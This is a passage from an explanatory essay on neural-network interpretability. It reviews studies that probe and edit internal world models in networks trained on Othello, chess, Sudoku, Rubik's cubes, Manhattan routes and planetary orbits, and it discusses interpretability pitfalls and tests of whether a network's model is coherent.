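The layer where a probe reads a representation most accurately may not be the best layer at which to start editing it. The nonlinear probes read Othello-GPT's board most accurately after the seventh of its eight layers, but the edits worked best when they began at the fourth layer and continued through every later layer.

In one example, Li and colleagues changed the color of the disc on C4 in the network's internal board at the fifth layer, but the next layer changed it back because later layers keep bringing in information from earlier moves, which the edit doesn't alter. Repeating the edit at further layers stopped the old color from returning. The edits failed if they started too early, because the first layers have not yet formed a reliable board. Starting too late changed the board but left too few layers to work out the new moves.

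So a tool that displays a patient's condition from one layer can't simply offer a button for changing it there.

### Deleting chess pieces

In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Adam Karvonen (2024) edited networks that had learned chess from written game records. He deleted the piece that a network was about to move by subtracting the probe's weights for that piece on that square. He didn't choose a piece at random because most legal moves would have stayed legal without it. The edit raised the share of the larger network's moves that were legal on the altered board from 40.5% to 92.0%. But it was crude, and erasing a white pawn on c2 also made the probe's readings of the other white pawns less clear.

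Karvonen also tested whether the network uses its estimate of the players' skill. The network won about 70% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, but only 17% when the games began with 20 random moves. A probe classed 99.4% of the players in the randomized games as weak, which suggested that the network was imitating bad players. When Karvonen added the direction for high skill minus low skill to the network's activations, its win rate in those games rose to 43%. Subtracting the direction in normal games cut the win rate from 70% to 12%. The network therefore acts on its estimate of skill, and imitation explains part of its poor play after random openings, which a chess master might have attributed to an inability to play unfamiliar positions.

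Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, repeated the deletion test on a larger scale and with better controls. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 94 million online games and edited it about 500,000 times with

x' = x + γu, where γ = η‖LayerNorm(x)‖ / ‖u‖

The vector u for deleting a piece is the negative of the probe's weights for that piece. LayerNorm is the rescaling that a transformer applies to activations before using them. The fraction makes the length of the push η times that of the rescaled activation, whatever the length of u. Davis and colleagues set η to 0.5. Much smaller values had little effect, and values above about 5 made the network output nonsense.

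They measured success by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that are legal on a given board:

P(B) = Σ yᵥ, over every token v that is legal on board B

where yᵥ is the probability that the network gives to v. For example, if the network gives three legal tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 0.9. This uses the whole prediction, whereas checking only the top move would ignore the rest.

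On the original board, the unedited network scored 99.7%. On the altered board it scored 41.0%, because the move it rated most likely, which typically took about 60% of the probability, had become illegal. Edits with linear probes raised the score to 88.8%, recovering about four fifths of the loss. Davis and colleagues also built edits from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), second networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features. These edits essentially failed, scoring about 41%, the same as no edit. All these scores are average probabilities, although the paper's abstract describes the results for the two kinds of edit as success rates of 88% and 41%.

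Davis and colleagues suspect that SAEs failed because nothing in their training favors the concepts of chess. An SAE learns to reconstruct activations from few features, and may combine unrelated facts about the board if that reduces the error.

The most useful control was a random push of the same length as the probe's. It left the network's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the probe's push, so the size of the push can't explain the result. Another control added the network's own activation from six tokens later in the game, and the score on that later board was only 62%. This control is less informative because adding a later position without removing the current one leaves a mixture of the two.

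The edits can be specific. For example, after White's pawn moved to e4 and Black's to d5, the network gave a 75.8% probability to White capturing on d5. Davis and colleagues edited four squares at once, putting the d5 pawn back on d7 and moving Black's e7 pawn to e5, where it blocks White's pawn. After the edit, the network gave a 76% probability to moving the d2 pawn and almost none to moving the blocked pawn.

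In this network, linear probes decoded the board best at layers seven and eight, with about 95% accuracy. SAE-based probes did best at layer ten, but reached only 88%. A linear probe given only the network's input vectors, before any layer had run, already reached 78%. Davis and colleagues warn that a probe that decodes the board accurately may not work for editing the network's representation of it, because the probe may pick up correlations that the network ignores.

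### Training a network to rely on the state

The Othello and chess networks learned to represent the board as a by-product of predicting moves. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (Gupta, Leslie and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of training networks to predict the state directly. Its transformers received the colors of the 24 squares of a scrambled 2×2×2 Rubik's cube and learned to output the shortest solution. Some first learned to predict all 24 colors after a series of random moves, and others learned both tasks together. Linear probes read the state of the cube more accurately from both groups than from transformers trained only to solve it.

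Gupta and colleagues then replaced the whole cube in the middle of a run. For each square i, let vᵢ be the probe's weights for its real color and wᵢ those for the color they wanted. The edit is

h' = (I − Σ vᵢvᵢᵀ/‖vᵢ‖²)h + Σ αᵢwᵢ

The first term removes the part of the activation h along each old color's direction, and the second adds the new colors. They raised each αᵢ until the probe read the new color by a clear margin, then rescaled the edited activation to the original length of h. The replacement cube was as far from solved as the real one, but no next move was good for both.

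The networks trained on the state chose a good move for the replacement cube more often, including with the 3×3×3 cube. Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that these networks rely more on their representation of the cube. The networks trained on the state also solved more cubes. After a final round of reinforcement learning, accuracy on the 3×3×3 cube was 17% without state training, 28% when state training came first and 30% when the two tasks were combined.

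Greater reliance is plausible, but the edits alone don't establish it. The probes were also more accurate on the networks trained on the state, so the edits may have been more precise. If the probe read the state poorly, a network that relied on it just as heavily would also be hard to steer. In addition, the formula removes the old colors cleanly only if their directions are at right angles. If two directions coincide, it subtracts the same component twice, which reverses it instead of removing it.

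### Pathways the network does not normally use

An edit can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how with a network small enough to work through by hand. It turns an input x into three activations, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first activation equals the input but has no effect on the output. The second could change the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output.

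Suppose we want the network to treat an input of 1 as if it were 3. A common method, activation patching, runs it on both inputs and transfers the difference along a chosen direction v of length 1:

h' = h + (v·h_other − v·h)v

Let v point halfway between the first two activations, so v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The activations for the two inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3), and the patch turns the first into (2, 1, 1). The output is then 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as for the second input. The patch works by using the difference in the first activation, which doesn't affect the output, to change the second, which does affect the output but which the network normally leaves at 0. The result could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the network stores its input along v.

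Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In a sentence where Mary and John go shopping and John then gives the milk to somebody, the model should predict "Mary" as the recipient. It does this partly by tracking which name came first. They searched for a direction that would reverse this information and make "John" the more likely prediction.

The researchers found such a direction inside an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Patching it reduced the model's preference for "Mary", measured in log-odds, by 46.7%. But at least three quarters of the dimensions of the MLP's activation space have no effect on its output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, which should have made no difference, the reduction was only 13.5%. Replacing the MLP's entire activation slightly strengthened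 the preference for "Mary". They even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

Patching a direction in the residual stream worked much better. It reduced the preference by 140.7%, and a reduction above 100% means the model preferred "John" on average. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads ignore, the reduction was still 127.5%. The residual stream is a safer place to search because everything the earlier layers have computed for that token passes through it, so information cannot bypass the edit. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching there and adding further checks.

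They also acknowledge an objection to the word "illusion". If we describe the small network's activations with rotated axes, the misleading direction becomes the one that carries the input, and we reach the opposite verdict. They reply that in real models the boundaries between parts are not arbitrary, since attention and MLPs do different jobs. They also expect such a direction in every MLP that lies between two parts of the model that exchange a fact, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the exchange. This seems right, but it is an argument from plausibility and doesn't settle individual cases.

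The game edits are less exposed to the problem because their directions come from probes. Each step of a probe's training adds a multiple of an activation to the probe's weights or subtracts one. In the small network the middle activation is always zero, so a probe that starts from zero weights learns a direction like (1, 0, 1). Adding twice this direction to the activation (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 0, 3), and the output becomes 3 by the normal route. The protection is only partial, because real probes may start from random weights and activations along unused directions in real networks are rarely exactly zero. But the Othello, chess and cube edits were also all made in the residual stream.

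### Maps that fit any network

A more general objection is that the experimenter has too much freedom. Researchers often say that a network implements an algorithm if edits to the network have the same effects as edits to the algorithm's steps, an idea called causal abstraction. To find the matching parts, they transform the activations x with an invertible function φ, called an alignment map. They then replace part of φ(x) and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. If φ is a rotation, this edits the activations along straight directions, but the definition allows any invertible function.

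*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map between them is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under fairly mild conditions. The main conditions are that no layer loses information about the input, and that at every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would produce it. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the inputs from the activations, work out what the algorithm would answer, and choose an activation that produces that answer. Because the map itself carries out the algorithm, the match reveals nothing about the network.

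In practice, researchers can find such a map even when the network can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used the same kind of sentence about two people and an algorithm that records the order of the names. They trained nonlinear maps so that swapping this record between two sentences would change the model's answer in the same way as the algorithm's. The maps succeeded 100% of the time on language models with random weights. One of these models began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps of training, but an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly throughout.

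One reply is that the theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, not that one can learn it from limited data and apply it to new cases. Sutter and colleagues' maps failed when tested on names absent from the maps' training data. A second reply is that linear maps followed the model's real ability much more closely than nonlinear ones, and came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. Even so, the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too had learned some of the task.

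Allowing only linear maps can also miss information that the network represents, as the failed linear probes for black and white discs showed. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be and recommend judging case by case.

The objection is weaker against Li and colleagues' gradient edits, although their probe was nonlinear. They trained the probe only to read the board and looked at the moves afterwards, whereas Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to produce the right answers. Li and colleagues tuned the starting layer to get the best results, but this gave them far less freedom than choosing an arbitrary map would have.

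### Which tests hold up

The Othello edits are the most convincing because the network produced complete sets of legal moves for boards it had never encountered, which an unused pathway is very unlikely to do by accident. The chess edits are also convincing, though their effect was less complete, and other studies should copy their random-push control. The evidence supports the network's use of the name-order direction in the residual stream, but not the one in the MLP. A match that depends on an unrestricted nonlinear map is evidence about a network only if the map also works on new cases and fails on an untrained network.

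Outside games, no set of rules determines which outputs are correct after an edit, so someone has to predict beforehand what the edit should change. For example, before researchers switch off a medical network's representation of iron deficiency, a doctor could predict which diagnoses should become less likely and which should be unaffected. Without such a prediction, almost any change in the output could be counted as a success.

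A failed edit is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The SAE-based edits failed on the same chess network that linear probes could edit, so the problem was the SAE directions, not the network's use of the board. A network may also store a fact in several places, or have backup parts that become active when an edit disables the usual ones. If an auditor changes a patient's sex in the activations and the recommendation stays the same, the network may still be using the patient's sex.

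## When the network's units differ from the expert's

A probe can detect only the features that someone has thought to label. Linear probes for black and white discs did poorly on Othello-GPT because it represented discs as "mine" and "yours". It still represented the board square by square, as a player would. A network trained on Sudoku does not represent the grid cell by cell, so a player who checked it that way would wrongly conclude that it was not tracking much of the grid.

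### Sudoku by row, column and box

Solving a Sudoku puzzle means filling in a 9 × 9 grid, starting from a few given digits (the clues), so that each row, each column and each of the nine 3 × 3 boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 2.7 million puzzles. Each training text listed the clues, an end marker, and then the moves of an ordinary solving program, including its wrong guesses. Each placement, such as a 7 in row 5, column 5, was a single token. The trained network solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

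Kniazev and Fijalkow first trained a linear probe for each cell to predict its digit from the activations at the end-of-clues marker. Accuracy levelled off at about 80%, even though the network solves nearly every puzzle. They then probed for facts such as whether there is a 7 in row 5. There are 243 such facts (nine digits for each of 27 rows, columns and boxes), and linear probes recovered all of them perfectly in the middle layers. Probes for candidates, the digits that could still go in an empty cell, were also perfect from the fourth layer to the sixth.

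The cell in row 5, column 5 shows why candidates are easy to decode from these facts and filled cells are not. Let r be 1 if row 5 contains a 7 and 0 if it doesn't, and define c and b in the same way for column 5 and the central box. If the cell is empty, 7 is a candidate exactly when

r + c + b = 0

A linear probe can add up r, c and b and check whether the total is below one half. All three are 1 both when the cell already holds a 7 and when the cell is empty but there are 7s elsewhere in its row, column and box.

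Knowing which digits are in every row, column and box isn't enough to determine which digit is in a given cell. Suppose one grid has 7s at (row 5, column 1), (row 1, column 5) and (row 4, column 4), and another has them at (5, 5), (1, 4) and (4, 1). Both have 7s in rows 1, 4 and 5, in columns 1, 4 and 5, and in the same three boxes, but only the second has one in the central cell. If a network represented only the 243 facts, no probe could distinguish these two arrangements. The 80% accuracy shows that this network keeps some information about individual cells, but it needs little to find legal moves, which depend only on which cells are full and which digits are already in each row, column and box.

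The directions of the candidate probes fit this account. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, and is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. If each candidate direction is the sum of three equally long, mutually perpendicular directions for the cell's row, column and box, then two cells that share only a row should have a similarity of 1/3, because they have one of the three directions in common. Cells that share a row and a box should have a similarity of 2/3, and cells that share nothing should have 0. At the sixth layer, the average similarities were about 0.33, 0.65 and 0.

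These facts are also easy to get from the clues, since checking whether row 5 contains a 7 only requires looking for nine possible tokens. The representation therefore barely counts as *learned* in the strict sense defined earlier. But the digit in a cell is even easier to get, because a single token gives it. Training determined which of these easy facts the network would store in a convenient form.

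### What the Sudoku network uses

To test whether the network uses these facts, Kniazev and Fijalkow took the network's top-rated placement in each of 300 puzzles. They left the clues alone but changed the activations to indicate that the digit was already in the cell's row, column and box, by copying the components along those three probe directions from a run in which the digit had been placed. The network's top prediction changed in 99% of cases. At the most effective layer, the score for the original placement fell from 16.8 to −7.9, and the new top choice was a legal move on the original grid in about 73% of cases, so the edit had not simply scrambled the calculation.

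The 99% figure is less informative than it looks because the same edit changed the top prediction at least 95% of the time even in the earliest layers, before the stable representation had formed. A random push of the same size, like the one in the chess experiments, would have been a useful control. Kniazev and Fijalkow acknowledge that they tried only one kind of edit to these directions.

Their experiments on the network's parts are more specific. One attention head mostly reads columns 4 to 6. When they replaced the head's output with its average, the scores for illegally repeating a digit rose by 1.4 in those columns and fell slightly in the others.

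They also found 91 neurons in the last layer that detect what Sudoku players call a naked single, an empty cell with only one candidate left. Every cell has one or two of these neurons, which fire only when that cell is a naked single. A firing neuron raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell by about 3, so it doesn't indicate which digit belongs there. In 98.8% of cases the earlier layers have already ranked the correct digit first within the cell, and the boost only has to lift it above placements in other cells. On 1,000 grids with two naked singles, Kniazev and Fijalkow disabled the neurons for the cell that the network was about to fill. The probability of that placement fell by 0.59, and the score for the other naked single hardly changed.

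So a player's terms describe one part of this network very well and another part badly. The naked-single neurons may result partly from the training data, because the solving program always filled naked singles first. A network trained on other solutions might not have them. Kniazev and Fijalkow studied only one network and one kind of puzzle.

### Reusing a probe

Finding the right terms takes work, so it would help if a probe built for one situation worked in others. But a probe's cutoff may not suit a new situation, as happened with the Sudoku probes. When Kniazev and Fijalkow applied them later in the solving process, the share of completely correct readings fell toward zero, because they had set the cutoff between present and absent digits on much emptier grids. The probes still scored present digits higher than absent ones, so the network had not lost the information about the grid.

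Chawla, Hall and Lovato (*MetaOthello*, 2026) studied reuse across tasks by training single networks on pairs of games. All but one pair included ordinary Othello. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs in a line. In another, trapped discs disappear, and the rules for legal moves also differ. A third, called Iago, is ordinary Othello with the square names scrambled, so the token for C4 might mean G7.

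Board probes for ordinary Othello and the first variant pointed in nearly the same directions, with a similarity of about 0.95. The similarity was about 0.67 for the variant with disappearing discs. But Chawla and colleagues could edit the network's representation of the board in one game using the other game's probe nearly as well as with the game's own probe, so the network had one representation for both sets of rules.

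For Iago, the similarity was 0.03, no better than for random directions. Chawla and colleagues then looked for the rotation R that best turns one game's probe directions, W₁, into the other's, W₂. It minimizes

‖W₁R − W₂‖², subject to RᵀR = I

The condition lets R rotate or reflect the whole set of directions, but not stretch it or change the angles within it. After the rotation, the similarity was 0.98. Random directions reached 0.68 after the same treatment, which makes the 0.98 less impressive. They scored that high because 192 directions in a space of 512 dimensions leave a lot of room to line them up.

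In a second, more convincing test, Chawla and colleagues fitted one rotation to the activations themselves, using the same games written in both sets of names. They then gave the network new games in ordinary names and applied the rotation at a single layer. Whichever layer they chose, except the last, the network predicted the legal moves under their scrambled names almost perfectly. Without the rotation, it did far worse than random guessing.

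An expert could therefore reuse a board probe on a task that looks different, but only after someone had fitted the rotation using examples of the same state in both forms. An expert who tried the probe without the rotation would find nothing and might report that the network lacked that knowledge. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) tested in *mOthello* whether a probe trained on one set of move names works directly on another. According to Chawla and colleagues, the representations in that study aligned only when the two sets shared some tokens.

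Reuse can also fail on unusual cases. Some sequences of moves are legal both in ordinary Othello and in the game with disappearing discs, but those longer than about 12 moves almost never occur in the training data for the second game. On these sequences, the probe for the second game was only 67% accurate at the fifth layer, compared with 99% for the ordinary probe. The network still represented the ordinary board accurately, but its representation of the other board had degraded, which tests on typical games would not have revealed.

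In all these experiments, both games were in the same network. Activations in separate networks usually have different numbers of dimensions, so a rotation between them may not be possible. Instead, one can fit a map that estimates network A's activations from network B's, hA ≈ MhB + m. If a probe for A computes w·hA, substituting the map gives (Mᵀw)·hB plus a constant, so the equivalent probe for B is Mᵀw. An edit adds a vector to A's activations, so transferring it to B needs a second map, fitted from A to B. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) sets out both rules, which give the same answer when the map is a rotation.

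Such transfers are unreliable. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved directions that control the language of a reply from a small Gemma model to a larger one. The directions worked well for some languages and poorly for others. A geographer who moved a probe to a new model would have to check it again for each region.

### Finding the units without a rulebook

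Sudoku's rules refer to rows, columns and boxes, so these were obvious units to try. In a domain without such rules, a network's mistakes can suggest its units. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) gives the example of 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which equals 833. Language models are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831, although 831 is much closer. This suggests that they represent numbers digit by digit.

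Levy and Geva tested this by training probes that place each digit t at a point on a circle, (cos 2πt/10, sin 2πt/10), so that 9 is next to 0. The probes got every digit of a new number right about 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe that placed the whole number on a single circle was right less than 1% of the time. When they edited the model's internal representation to shift one digit by five, the output changed exactly as intended in 10–15% of cases, though it was close in about half.

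Whole numbers can still be decoded. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, used probes built from many waves of different lengths and recovered whole numbers almost perfectly from the input vectors of most models they tried. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, where the wave probe did poorly even though the model made errors on fewer than 0.4% of additions and subtractions, so it presumably represents numbers in some other way.

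The examples used to train a probe also matter. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found that number probes trained on ordinary sentences also worked on arithmetic prompts, but not the other way round. A doctor should therefore supply real case notes and not only tidy test sentences.

Another approach is to let probes form their own classes of words. *Asking without Telling* (2020) did this and compared the classes with linguists' categories. A match is good evidence that the network represents the linguists' category, or something close to it. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the classes also depend on the probe and on how the text is split into tokens.

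The network's units may also have no name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should coin new words for them. If researchers call a neuron "sentiment", they will tend to assume that it represents what people mean by the word. One objection is that longer descriptions in existing words would do, but Hewitt and colleagues reply that these are cumbersome and hard to combine. The examples so far support the objection, since "mine", "a 7 in row 5" and "the tens digit" are all plain English. But researchers found these units by guessing them, which they could do only because the words existed. Networks that play chess better than people may well have concepts that no player would guess.

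*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about two agents that predict the same observations using different hidden variables. The first agent's concept is guaranteed to be a function of the second's variables if and only if it meets two conditions. Each of two observations must be enough on its own to reveal the concept, and once the concept is known, neither observation can give any further information about the other. The temperature of a gas meets both conditions, because either of two distant samples reveals it and it accounts for everything they have in common. Iron deficiency fails the first condition, because tiredness alone doesn't reveal it. Even when the guarantee holds, the function might be too complicated for a simple probe.

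### When several vocabularies fit

Sometimes more than one set of terms seems to fit a network. Two teams studied small networks that combine two shuffles of five objects into one. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that the networks represent shuffles as matrices and multiply them. Stander, Yu and colleagues concluded that the networks sort shuffles into families, such as all those that move the first object to fifth place (*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, 2023). Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later found a more detailed structure that accounts for both teams' observations (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024).

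Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not work by families of shuffles and got similar results, so the interventions could not settle which explanation was right. They therefore used a stricter test, which was whether an explanation made it possible to prove a minimum accuracy for the network faster than by trying every input. They proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks using their own explanation, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. They could not prove a minimum accuracy for any of the networks using the explanation by families. The test is a good one, but it needs a mathematical definition of the right answer, which a medical network does not have.

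A network can have a very large number of rival explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to report whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They found 85 parts of it that could each do the task alone, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per part. Larger networks had more explanations, but networks trained on several tasks had fewer, so it is unclear what to expect of a large language model. Méloux and colleagues note that one can pragmatically accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network's behavior.

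That may be enough for inspection, but the choice of terms matters more for repair. In the Sudoku network, candidates and row, column and box facts can both be decoded perfectly from the middle layers. Suppose someone wants the network to stop treating 7 as a candidate for the central cell and pushes the activations along that cell's candidate direction. Because this direction is similar to those of the 20 other cells that share a row, column or box with the central cell, the push should also lower their readings for 7. The drop should be about two thirds as large in four of them and a third as large in the other 16. These side effects would be unexpected to someone thinking in terms of individual cells rather than rows, columns and boxes.

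## One coherent model or many rules of thumb

An expert can examine only a fraction of the cases a network will handle. If the network has one model of its subject, correct readings in the examined cases are good evidence about the rest. But if it has many separate rules that happened to give the right answers in those cases, an untested case may depend on a rule that nobody has observed.

A world model is coherent if the network treats the same state the same way however it was reached, distinguishes between different states, and uses one set of rules for every task that depends on the state. For example, a navigation network should offer a driver at a given corner the same onward routes whichever way the driver arrived. It should not confuse that corner with another, and it should assume the same streets when estimating a distance as when planning a route.

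### Why accurate predictions are not enough

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 goes wrong only when at least one column is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board.

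A deterministic finite automaton is a system with a finite list of states and a fixed rule for which state each move leads to, such as a street map or a board game. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered such a system if it allows exactly the legal moves in every state. But a network whose predictions are almost always right may have recovered very little of the system's structure.

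The reason is a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s. It implies that for any two different states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other, though that sequence may be long. If a column has room for three more discs on one board and four on another, a player can drop three discs there on either board but a fourth only on the second, so a test that checks only the next move will miss the difference.

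### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues based two tests on this idea and applied them to networks trained on routes through Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training text consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network was trained on shortest routes, one on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one on random walks. All three gave valid directions between new pairs of intersections at least 96% of the time.

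The compression test checks whether a network treats two routes to the same state alike. The researchers chose an intersection, a destination, and two routes leading to that intersection. They sampled 30 continuations from the network after one route and checked whether it also accepted them after the other. A direction counted as accepted if the network gave it a probability above 1%, and a single rejected continuation meant failure.

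The distinction test uses routes to two different states. Suppose a driver can go east twice from one corner but not from another. The network should accept "east, east" after a route to the first corner and reject it after a route to the second. Recall is the share of real differences like this one that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the differences in its output that are real.

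| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (precision / recall) | Valid routes with 0% / 10% / 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 99% / 8% / 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 96% / 3% / 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 99% / 100% / 74% |

A geographer who relied on the probe would have passed all three networks. Even the best one, from which the probe read the location correctly 99% of the time, failed the compression test for half the states. Failing a state for one mismatch in 30 samples is strict, but Vafa and colleagues report that the number of samples made little difference, so occasional errors probably don't explain the failures. How far ahead they looked mattered much more. When they compared only the next turn, the random-walk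 network passed every time.

For the detours, they replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. When they replaced one turn in ten, the network trained on shortest routes almost never produced a valid route. This is partly because shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so the network had no examples of recovering from one. The network trained on random walks, which contained every kind of turn, handled the detours well.

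The researchers also drew the map that each network's routes implied. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could. When a route took a turn that did not exist, the algorithm added the new street that allowed it to follow as many of the remaining directions as possible. The resulting maps had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and flyovers crossing other streets. As a control, the researchers drew a map from correct routes with random errors inserted at the random-walk network's error rate. This map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the network's errors were not random mistakes in reproducing an accurate map.

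The version of Othello-GPT trained on random legal games did better. It scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures, and at least 96% of its games stayed legal at every detour rate. The version trained on championship games scored zero for compression, and only 5% of its games stayed legal when 10% of its moves were replaced. The compression scores mostly concern openings, because two random games rarely reach the same board later on.

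In both domains, random data produced a more coherent model than purposeful data. This is a problem for medicine, where the records are purposeful, like those of championship games. Doctors choose tests and treatments for good reasons, so a network trained on their notes will have few examples of what follows from an unusual choice.

### Orbits without gravity

A network might pass these tests and still apply its model to only one task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a network that predicts the motion of planets has learned Isaac Newton's laws. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict them. Newton's laws explain the ellipses and also apply to falling apples and tides.

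Their method, the inductive bias probe, tests how a network generalizes from a few examples. It is simplest in a game such as Othello:

1. Choose the world model to test, meaning a rule φ that gives the state for each input. Here φ turns a list of moves into a board.
2. Invent a task by labelling every board 0 or 1 at random. Two lists of moves that lead to the same board get the same label.
3. Train a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples.
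4. Record the copy's answers m(x) on new inputs x.
5. Repeat this for 100 invented tasks, starting from the original network each time, and compare the answers for pairs of inputs.

Two scores summarize the comparison:

R = P(m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′))

D = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

R is low if the network gives different answers for the same board, and D is low if it treats different boards as the same. The scores have an advantage over an ordinary probe because they depend only on whether two boards are the same, not on whether the network represents discs as black and white or as "mine" and "yours".

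For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the sun and planets over time. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. When it predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeated the last position.

The state consisted of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the invented tasks were simple functions of these quantities. The network did poorly. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

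The researchers then trained it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find the law behind the network's predictions. On five samples of solar systems it returned five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A simple method that received the true state and the same training examples led to Newton's law all five times.

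A light planet's orbit barely depends on its own mass, so a network given only positions may be unable to work out the force. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this problem by including two known forces from each test orbit in the training data, which left only the distance to vary. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body's motion reveals the other's mass. Symbolic regression again returned a wrong law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

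The five strange formulas show that the network's predictions of force did not follow Newton's law. But symbolic regression returns a formula even when no simple law fits, so the network may not follow any of them.

Five kinds of network trained on Othello also scored poorly on the inductive bias probe, although more than 99% of their top predictions were legal. The transformer scored 0.70 for R and 0.62 for D, no better than the 0.71 and 0.84 of an untrained transformer. It was especially likely to treat different boards alike when they had the same legal moves. That makes sense for a network trained only to predict legal moves, but it would be a serious fault if someone used the network to judge who is winning.

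Training on moves still raised the transformer's accuracy at learning which color had more discs from 75% to 96%. A network can represent the board accurately and still generalize from some other feature when it has only 100 examples of a new task. The inductive bias probe is therefore better evidence of how a network will handle new tasks than of whether it currently represents the board accurately.

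### Tests on large language models

Vafa and colleagues (2024) also gave language models puzzles about three people sitting in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated the two sets consistently only 21% of the time. The other models did so between 8% and 53% of the time.

The 2025 study gave three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a small version of the force test. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest without being told that these numbers were forces. Most results on five simulated systems were poor. The models had presumably read about Newton's law many times but failed to recognize where it applied. They also had to write out 450 numbers in one answer, so careless calculation may explain some of the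 errors. Newer models have since overtaken those in both studies, so the scores may not hold for current systems.

### From Kepler to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit network failed because of how its developers set it up. They identify three problems and a remedy for each.

The first problem was how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. Every token started with a random vector, so neighboring bins started out no more alike than distant ones, and the network had to learn their order from data. When Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the trained token vectors, it recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. The vectors for points on a circular orbit formed four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. A network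 needs accurate positions to calculate the distances that gravity depends on.

Experiments with simple waves showed how the problem grows. With D training tokens and V bins, the error in the map was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map as good. The simplest fix is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions have similar inputs from the start.

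This diagnosis is plausible but incomplete. The probe read the token vectors before any layer had run, and later layers may have computed the planets' positions more precisely. They must have done so in some form for the network to predict orbits so well.

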